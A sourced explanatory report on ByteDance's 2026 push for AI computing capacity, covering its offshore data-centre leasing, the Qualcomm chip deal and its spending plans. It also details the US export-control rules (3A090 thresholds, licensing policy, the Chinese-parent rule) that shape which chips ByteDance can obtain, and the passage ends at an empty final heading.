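# ByteDance's computing capacity abroad and its Qualcomm chip deal under US export controls

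## What ByteDance was reported to be doing in May 2026

ByteDance is a Beijing-based internet company known abroad mainly for TikTok. In China it runs the video app Douyin, the news app Toutiao and Doubao, the country's most widely used AI chatbot. In May 2026 press reports said that, to get more computing power for AI, ByteDance was securing capacity in data centres outside China and had agreed to buy millions of AI chips from Qualcomm, an American company best known for mobile phone chips. The reports presented both moves as ways around US export controls, which stop the most powerful AI chips from going to Chinese companies without the US government's permission.

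Much of this is based on anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Firmer evidence comes from the published US rules, a few statements by ByteDance executives, and Qualcomm's announcement in late April that it had won a large data-centre customer, which it did not name.

### Why the company needs so much computing power

AI companies measure use in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. In December 2025, when Doubao passed 100 million daily users, ByteDance's models were handling more than 50 trillion tokens a day, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100m DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025). TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) put the figure above 120 trillion by March 2026. TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026) reported 180 trillion a day in June, which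 is about two billion a second.

The March and June figures come from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, which benefits from reporting large numbers. They include traffic from business customers who rent the models, so dividing them by the number of chatbot users would not give usage per person. The number of chatbot users has also grown. Simonetta, in *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, reported that Doubao had more than 300 million monthly users around the time of the May reports, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) put the number above 382 million in August.

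Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, attributed the growth to AI video and agents. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, such as looking things up, writing code, running it and checking the result. Each step calls the model again, and the model usually has to process the earlier steps again. A speaker quoted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) estimated that this can take 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question and answer. So a company that moves its users from chatting to agents can need far more computing power without gaining users.

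ByteDance has been trying to do that. Cheng's *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (2026) reported that Volcano Engine formed a partnership in April with the founder of OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, to run a Chinese mirror of the project's ClawHub site. Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, promised more resources for business customers as agents become practical, according to Yicai Global's *China's ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026). Simonetta linked the Qualcomm purchase directly to these agent services. Older parts of the business, such as recommendation systems, advertising and cloud services, also need AI computing, according to GMT Eight's *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026).

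### Training, inference, chips and licences

AI needs computing power for training and inference. To train a model, a computer processes an enormous amount of text, images or video and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. For a leading model, this takes thousands of chips, connected by very fast links, working together for weeks or months. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a step of a task. A single answer needs only a few chips, and the work can be spread over many sites, but it runs continuously and grows with every user and agent.

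The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that ByteDance was training a model with perhaps 10 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), a Chinese article that mainly relays a Bloomberg report.

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia is their leading supplier. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. The same GPU can train one model and later run a different one. An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is less flexible. It does one kind of work, often for one customer, but can do it more cheaply or with less electricity. ASICs suit inference, which means running a trained model, because it repeats the same few operations. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026) described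 the Qualcomm chips as ASICs for heavy workloads in ByteDance's data centres.

Companies that design chips, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, usually do not make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures chips for others. Foundries have limited capacity on their most advanced production lines, and a big, established customer has a better chance of getting some of it. This seems to be part of Qualcomm's appeal to ByteDance. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm on a processor of its own partly to help secure foundry capacity.

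An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the relevant rules. When BIS requires a licence, nobody may export the item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country until BIS agrees. BIS can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions. If no licence is required, the sale can go ahead.

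The licence requirement may depend on the item, the destination, the recipient or the use. Whether an AI chip is a "covered chip", one that needs a licence for sale to a Chinese company, depends on its measured performance. Since November 2023 it has also mattered where the buyer's parent company is based, so a delivery to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore is not exempt just because it is outside China.

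### How much ByteDance planned to spend

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported the first figure for ByteDance's 2026 spending on AI infrastructure, 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion). Reuters' *ByteDance plans to spend $23b towards AI infrastructure in 2026* called the plan preliminary and said the agency could not immediately verify it. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) relayed that about 85 billion yuan of the total was for AI processors, and that ByteDance expected to lease more data-centre capacity abroad as a second way of gaining access to advanced chips.

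On 9 May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion, citing two people familiar with the matter (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). One of them attributed the increase partly to rising memory-chip prices, so some of the extra money would buy no additional computing power. A larger share of the spending than before was going to Chinese-made chips.

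Less than three weeks later, on 27 May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported a much higher figure. It said that the company was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 amount, and would pay for much of it from its roughly $50 billion profit from 2025. Asia Tech Review gave the range in Bloomberg's report as 400 to 500 billion yuan, with a possible $100 billion in 2027. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft* added that the figures were preliminary and that ByteDance would review them every quarter.

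The May figures do not strictly contradict each other, because "more than" $30 billion is a minimum and "as much as" $70 billion is the maximum of an amount still under discussion. Asia Tech Review went further than Bloomberg, writing that ByteDance had "committed" to the larger sum.

Accounts also differ on the 2025 spending figure to compare with the $70 billion. The Financial Times put it at about 150 billion yuan, according to SiliconANGLE, or some $21 billion at the December 2025 exchange rate. Asia Tech Review and Rallies both used $25 billion. The gap may come from exchange rates or from what each source counted as AI spending. $70 billion would be more than three times the lower figure and a little under three times the higher one.

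The sources disagree more seriously about the period the $70 billion covers, which could halve the annual figure. It is much more likely to be 2026 alone, because Bloomberg wrote "this year" and a possible $100 billion for 2027 alone is inconsistent with a two-year total of $70 billion. Simonetta, also citing Bloomberg, spread the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027. That would make about $35 billion a year, which is consistent with the South China Morning Post's number.

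Even the ceiling of $70 billion is small by American standards, though very large for a Chinese company. According to Simonetta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group expected 13 listed Chinese firms to spend a combined $139 billion that year. ByteDance is unlisted and so not among the 13, but at $70 billion it would spend about half as much as all of them together.

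No later report has replaced the $70 billion figure, and in November IT之家 still gave the plan as up to $70 billion. In early September ByteDance lined up a $29.6 billion loan, its largest abroad, although the banks had not yet signed when Dina (2026) described it in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*. The official purpose was general corporate needs, which Dina took to mean data centres. Later that month The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported that profit for January to June had fallen slightly, to $20 billion. Two such halves would give $40 billion, well short of the planned $70 billion, which makes the borrowing easy to understand.

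The 2027 figure looks less certain. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia products to Chinese suppliers after the new US restrictions, according to a Reuters report summarised on 3 December in TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). None of the three companies had decided how much to move.

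### The main events of 2026

- March: the Wall Street Journal reports on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use.
- Late April: Qualcomm announces its unnamed data-centre customer.
- 9 May: the South China Morning Post reports planned spending of more than 200 billion yuan.
- Late May: Bloomberg identifies Qualcomm's customer as ByteDance and, on 27 May, reports the $70 billion discussion.
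- 31 May: BIS publishes guidance stating that its licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent is still in force.
- 24 June: Reuters reports talks on custom chip design, carried in The Business Times' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance* (2026).
- 29 June: Chen reports that ByteDance wants its next central processor (CPU) early in 2027.
- 3 September: Bloomberg reports the $29.6 billion loan.
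- Mid-October: Bloomberg reports that ByteDance is close to a custom-chip deal with MediaTek of Taiwan, according to Prior (2026), in *ByteDance Nears MediaTek ASIC Deal*.
- 19 November: BIS issues a rule requiring licences for covered chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies above a set size.

### What "working around export controls" can mean

Headlines about ByteDance use "bypass", "sidestep" and "workaround" more or less interchangeably. The words can refer to three different things, and whether anyone has broken the law depends on which one happened.

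One is smuggling, in which somebody sends a covered chip to a buyer who lacks the required licence, typically by hiding who the buyer is or where the chip will end up. The rule already forbids this, and the government's problem is catching it.

Another is a lawful deal arranged so that no step in it needs a licence, even if the chip is as powerful as any on the market. The obvious example is remote access, in which a company outside China buys the chips, keeps them in its own data centre outside China, and sells a Chinese customer time on them over a network. The customer never receives a chip, so a government that objects has to write a new rule.

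A designer can also build an AI chip that stays below the US limits and sell it openly. The limits are numerical and depend chiefly on total processing performance (a measure of computing power) and performance density (that power divided by the chip's area). Measurement determines whether a chip complies, and a government that wants to stop the sale of a compliant chip has to change the limits.

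The reports describe ByteDance's computing capacity abroad as a legal arrangement. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* used "bypass" in its headline, but the page included a post that described the companies' access to Nvidia hardware as legal. Stan called renting overseas data centres a workaround that Washington had just moved to close. Washington probably would not have needed a new rule if the practice had already been illegal.

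Okafor, in *ByteDance Plans $70B AI Infrastructure Spend for 2026*, used "sidestep" to describe both the offshore capacity and the Qualcomm deal. The word fits the Qualcomm deal only if the chips fall below US export limits or otherwise need no licence. That they do is an inference, because neither Simonetta nor Asia Tech Review gave performance figures for them. None of these accounts accuses ByteDance of smuggling.

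"Workaround" also implies a motive, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance meant to lease abroad to get access to better chips. But the company also has ordinary reasons to want computers outside China. More than 30% of its income comes from abroad, according to Asia Tech Review, and that business grew by nearly 50% in 2025. Renting is also its normal practice in China, where it occupies about a fifth of all data-centre capacity and leases most of it, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026).

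Some of the pressure to go abroad came from Beijing. According to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*, Chinese regulators had blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips after a year in which it bought more of them than any other Chinese company. A data centre in Malaysia or Norway gets around both the Chinese restriction and the US export controls.

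## Which chips need a licence, and what ByteDance can buy directly

The AI chips that need a licence for sale to a Chinese company are in category 3A090 on the US list of controlled goods. Since January 2026, BIS has been open to licensing chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and it has cleared ByteDance, among other companies. Few of the chips have arrived. According to most accounts, this is because of the Chinese government.

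### TPP, performance density and the 3A090 limits

Total processing performance, or TPP, comes from a short formula:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Most AI chips can work with numbers of several lengths. They can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because each one takes less computation. Total processing performance (TPP) evens this out by multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length, and where the results still differ, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise a faster speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over zeros. TPP excludes this speedup, so the advertised figure often has to be halved before calculating TPP.

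Performance density relates that power to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's dies in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only dies made with processes that produce three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each stayed under the TPP limit, and the buyer could wire many of them together.

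The category got paragraphs .a and .b from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put into effect on 17 November 2023. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version. BIS disagreed, but simplified the calculation anyway. The limits in the 2023 rule are:

- **3A090.a:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
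- **3A090.b:** a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92; or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

The upper thresholds are just below the figures for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6. Both paragraphs exclude chips with a TPP under 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, so most gaming graphics cards are not covered. The 2023 rule also created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for chips in 3A090.b. The seller notifies BIS before shipping to China, and BIS decides whether the sale can go ahead without a full licence.

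A data-centre chip that does 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 300 × 8 = 2,400. If its die measures 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a foundry can print in one piece, the density is 2,400 ÷ 800 = 3.0 and the chip falls in 3A090.b. Fitting the same speed onto 400 square millimetres would raise the density to 6.0 and move the chip up to 3A090.a. Spreading it over two dies with a total area of 1,600 square millimetres would lower the density to 1.5 and put the chip outside 3A090.

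A slight reduction in speed can have the same effect. At 297 trillion operations a second, the chip with the 800-square-millimetre die has a TPP of 2,376 and a density of 2.97. Neither paragraph applies, because the TPP is under 2,400 and the density is under 3.2.

### Where Nvidia's chips fall

Nvidia's H20 is almost exactly that chip. The table gives the TPP of four Nvidia chips, calculated from the company's published speeds without sparsity. The B200's die area is an estimate.

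| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | outside 3A090 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | over 20 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and the B200 has more than twice that of the H200. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they use the same processor, but they differ in memory bandwidth, which is how much data the chip can move to and from its memory each second. Bandwidth matters a great deal for inference, where the chip often spends more time loading the model's parameters from memory than calculating with them. The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, so it is better for inference than its TPP suggests.

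In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get a licence to send China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. So a chip below the 3A090 limits can still need a licence if BIS has written to its manufacturer. The government relented on the H20 within months, about half a year before it relented on the H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

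### Why the rules cover chips made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, and they can be shipped to China without passing through the US. The US claims authority over these shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to US export controls if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. The version for AI chips applies when the item also meets the 3A090 limits and is going to a listed country or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

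In practice, this test covers nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China, because chip designers depend on American design software, and foundries depend on American machines for etching, coating and inspecting silicon. The seller's nationality makes little difference. The same test would apply to a chip that ByteDance designed and TSMC manufactured.

The 2023 rule widened the list of countries covered by the controls well beyond China. BIS justified the controls by arguing that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers for AI that would help it surpass the US and its allies militarily.

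### The January 2026 licensing rule

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send 3A090.a chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could have the H200 and similar products, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule that carries this out, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the US and have a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

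The H200 is well under both ceilings. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gave as an example, is only just under them. Its TPP is about 20,900, based on AMD's published speed, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000. BIS seems to have set the ceilings around these two products. The B200 is far above the ceilings, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant, normally the chip's seller, must certify several things and support them with data. US regulators may still refuse the licence.

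Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the US. BIS measures this in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since the launch, it could send up to 500,000 to China. All Chinese buyers share that ceiling, so a large order from Tencent or Alibaba leaves less for ByteDance. The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

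An independent laboratory headquartered in the US must check every shipment in the US before export, but it may test a sample from each batch. It confirms the chips' total processing performance (TPP), their memory bandwidth, the amount of memory packaged with each chip and the speed of its connections to other chips.

A chip from Taiwan therefore has to travel through the US to reach China. It incurs a 25% tariff on entering the US, which Trump imposed by proclamation on the day the White House put the new policy in place. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the rule and the tariff together as carrying out Trump's announcement that the government would get 25% of the revenue. Chips shipped to China from any other country still face the presumption of denial.

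**Customers.** The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and obtain the buyer's procedures for checking who its customers are. It must also give BIS a list of everyone who will rent the chips remotely and who is located, or has a parent company, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

These conditions are especially awkward for ByteDance because its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells computing to other companies. It would have to identify the Chinese customers who rent licensed H200s. A cloud provider must also promise that, without BIS's agreement, it will not share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with any user not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop ByteDance from releasing a model trained on licensed H200s for public download.

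The concession applies only to end users located in China or Macau. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia that ordered the same H200s would still face a presumption of denial under the parent-company rule, so on paper the licensing policy for these chips is stricter for ByteDance in Malaysia than in China.

### What Washington licensed and what arrived

Nvidia's sale of AI chips to ByteDance stalled over the terms of the licence. The US government told Nvidia around 21 January that it would approve the sale, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026). By 4 February, Nvidia had still not accepted the customer-checking requirement as drafted, or some of the other conditions. Later that month, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s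 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Reuters reported that by mid-May, shortly before the reports about Qualcomm appeared, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, from Nvidia or through an intermediary. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, which summarises that report, attributed it to three people briefed on the licences and added that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. None of the chips had been delivered. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, saying it was protecting its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

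Beijing had been inconsistent about this. Reuters reported in January that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, the first of them for three unnamed internet companies. The buyers later pulled back, according to Engadget.

Some H200s reached China in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, testified on 14 July that there had been "very few" shipments and called the quantity "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). A month later the Financial Times gave the first figure for ByteDance, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. It said ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The same report put each company's US allowance at up to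 100,000 chips, whereas Reuters had reported 75,000 in May. BIS may have raised the allowance, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Depending on which allowance is correct, ByteDance had received about 10% to 13% of the chips it was allowed to buy.

The Financial Times also reported that Chinese regulators let small batches of the chips into mainland China and wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to leave the home market to Chinese chipmakers. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Chinese officials decide on each shipment separately, in a process that mirrors the American one. ByteDance therefore needs permission from both governments for the same chip.

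The US permission covers only chips that go to China, but Beijing wants most of them kept off the mainland. Hong Kong is one of the few places that can satisfy both governments, because it has its own customs border with the mainland but BIS has treated it as part of China for export licensing since 2020. Chinese regulators have told the companies they may ship the chips there. However, Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

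In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call that the company was no longer shipping licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, she said. She did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

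The $2.4 billion is the firmest figure for deliveries because it comes from the seller. At a roughly assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips for all Chinese customers combined. ByteDance may well have received more than the 10,000 reported in August, but neither it nor Nvidia has disclosed ByteDance's share.

Approvals far exceeded this. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that BIS must normally keep confidential. They show requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's and run from December 2025 to May 2026.

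Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) listed 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. That leaves about 607,000 for other buyers, presumably including ByteDance. Tencent's figure is twice the 75,000-chip maximum per buyer that Reuters reported in May, so the reported limits don't reliably show how many chips ByteDance could order.

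### ByteDance's edits to the sale conditions

On 2 December 2026 the same committee questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors for nearly nine hours. That night it published its own summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). According to the summary, Kessler sent Teter the proposed national security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them on to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. He combined the edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US government agencies.

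The committee put this under a heading that said Chinese military companies had helped write the conditions. The evidence for ByteDance is weaker. Reuters reported that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, but did not include ByteDance. It is also still unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted the edits, according to The News International's account of the Reuters report, *Alibaba, ByteDance's unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026).

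The timing suggests that the edits concerned the terms of individual licences more than the published rule. Nvidia was still negotiating those terms in February, three weeks after the rule took effect, and it objected to customer checks that its buyers would have to carry out. A seller would naturally ask its buyers what they could accept. But the official in charge of export controls then asked Nvidia to put the buyers' case to the rest of the government, which is unusual.

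Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee called reported front companies. When members raised reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The summary does not name the companies that made the request, so it is not evidence against ByteDance.

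Alibaba, ByteDance and the Commerce Department had made no statement by 3 December, according to The News International. The department's reply appeared a day later in *媒体：阿里、字节曾向美方提供英伟达芯片销华条件修改意见* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A spokesperson said that the department and other agencies had handled chip licensing carefully and professionally, that licensing officials routinely discuss proposed conditions with individual applicants, and that the final conditions were detailed, strict and sufficient to protect national security. This answers only part of the committee's charge, because the applicant was Nvidia and the committee's complaint was about the customers whose views Nvidia passed on.

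## The licence rule for companies with a Chinese parent

The parent-company rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, requires a licence for any covered chip going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company is. It is the main US obstacle to ByteDance buying Nvidia's best chips for a data centre of its own in Malaysia. But for about a year before June 2026, lawyers and officials disagreed about whether the rule still applied to the most powerful chips.

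### A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia

Suppose a Chinese internet company sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia, with local staff and a data centre in Johor, and a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell it machines containing Nvidia's B200 chips. Under the 2023 rule, the server maker needs a licence from BIS because the subsidiary's parent is in China. It could sell the same machines to a Malaysian-owned company without a licence. If that company then passed them on to the subsidiary, the transfer within Malaysia would also need a licence.

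The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, regardless of where they are registered. BIS lists the embargoed countries, which include China, as Country Group D:5. The rule applies to ByteDance because its headquarters are in Beijing, even though its holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands.

The term "ultimate parent" is less clear. Lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one, and BIS has not answered, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The answer could matter for a joint venture between a Chinese and a Malaysian company, but not for a subsidiary that ByteDance owns outright.

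### How the rule came into doubt

BIS originally put the rule in section 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations as an end-user control, which depends on who receives an item. The seller needed a licence if it had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a company with a Chinese parent. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China.

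In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for buyers and places that BIS considered safe. It moved chips in 3A090.a, such as the B200, from the licence requirement in section 744.23 to the new worldwide one in section 742.6, presumably because a worldwide requirement would cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies anyway. The weaker chips in 3A090.b stayed under section 744.23.

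On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's BIS announced in a press release that it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It left the text of the regulations unchanged. BIS twice drafted replacements but issued neither, according to Hawkins's June 2026 Bloomberg article, *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. Most people understood that BIS would keep enforcing the restrictions that had applied to 45 countries since 2023. BIS said nothing about buyers in the rest of the world, including Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia.

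The licence requirement for the strongest chips was now part of a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce. Taken literally, this had the odd result that the Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence for a chip in 3A090.b but could have bought the much more powerful B200 without one.

| Date | What BIS did | B200 for a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia | B200 for a Malaysian-owned buyer |
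|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Created the parent-company rule | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence needed | Licence needed, with exceptions |
| May 2025 | Announced non-enforcement | Disputed | Requirement not enforced |
| 31 May 2026 | Issued guidance | Licence needed | Requirement not enforced |

On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion by ruling that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. The ruling probably had little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

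### The guidance of 31 May 2026

"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper that began to circulate in Washington on Friday 29 May, argued that Chinese companies could now get the most advanced American AI chips without restriction. BIS responded with guidance on Sunday 31 May. The ByteDance reports had appeared days earlier, but Hawkins, as well as Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters, linked the guidance to the paper rather than to ByteDance.

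In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026), BIS said it still enforced the 2023 requirement for 3A090.a chips outside China. It reasoned that the 2023 requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule did not cover the earlier requirement. BIS would ignore the worldwide requirement only for buyers with no parent in China or the other listed places.

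Law firms described the rule's legal basis differently. Baker McKenzie called it, in effect, a return to the 2023 end-user control. Hogan Lovells said BIS was relying on section 742.6, under which a seller can be liable without knowing who the buyer's parent is. BIS's wording supports Hogan Lovells, because it cites section 742.6 as the source of the requirement. A server maker deceived by a Malaysian front company could therefore still have broken the rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt advised exporters and resellers to check where their customers' parent companies are based.

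On 17 June, BIS added a short clarification, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced* (2026), which confirmed that the guidance also covers servers and other products containing the chips. Leaving these products out would have mattered most to server makers.

### Did the requirement ever lapse?

An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Hawkins that any company that had shipped the chips to Chinese firms without a licence, even before 31 May, had violated the export controls. The best evidence that the licence requirement already applied is that BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad in its January 2026 licensing rule, four months before the dispute became public. It would have had little reason to keep a policy for reviewing applications that nobody needed to make. Hawkins reported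 that some companies did apply, including for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) also treats the 2023 requirement as in force.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, disagreed. He wrote on X that Chinese companies had been buying the chips and that "all of this was legal", because BIS had never updated its regulations to reflect what it was enforcing. He added that the guidance made such shipments "illegal again", according to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms outside*. Hawkins reported that some Trump officials and export-control specialists privately agreed that no licence requirement had been in effect before the guidance.

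"Legal" is probably too strong. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the text of section 742.6 required a licence throughout. But BIS had publicly promised not to enforce that text and had made no exception for Chinese subsidiaries, so a server maker that relied on the promise would have a reasonable defence if BIS tried to punish it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, also states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This weakens BIS's claim to have been enforcing one part of section 742.6 all along, unless the statement refers only to the requirements that were new in 2025.

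The anonymous paper also claimed that BIS had given a company a written advisory opinion in spring 2026 confirming that it needed no licence. The paper offered no evidence, and the BIS official told Hawkins the claim was false. Asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said only that the agency was reviewing its records.

Even on McGuire's reading, Nvidia could not have sold the chips directly to the subsidiary. An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin that BIS had imposed a separate licence requirement on the company by letter, so the guidance changed nothing for it. Hawkins says AMD is under similar restrictions. The possible gap was for companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them.

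### Where "hundreds of thousands" came from

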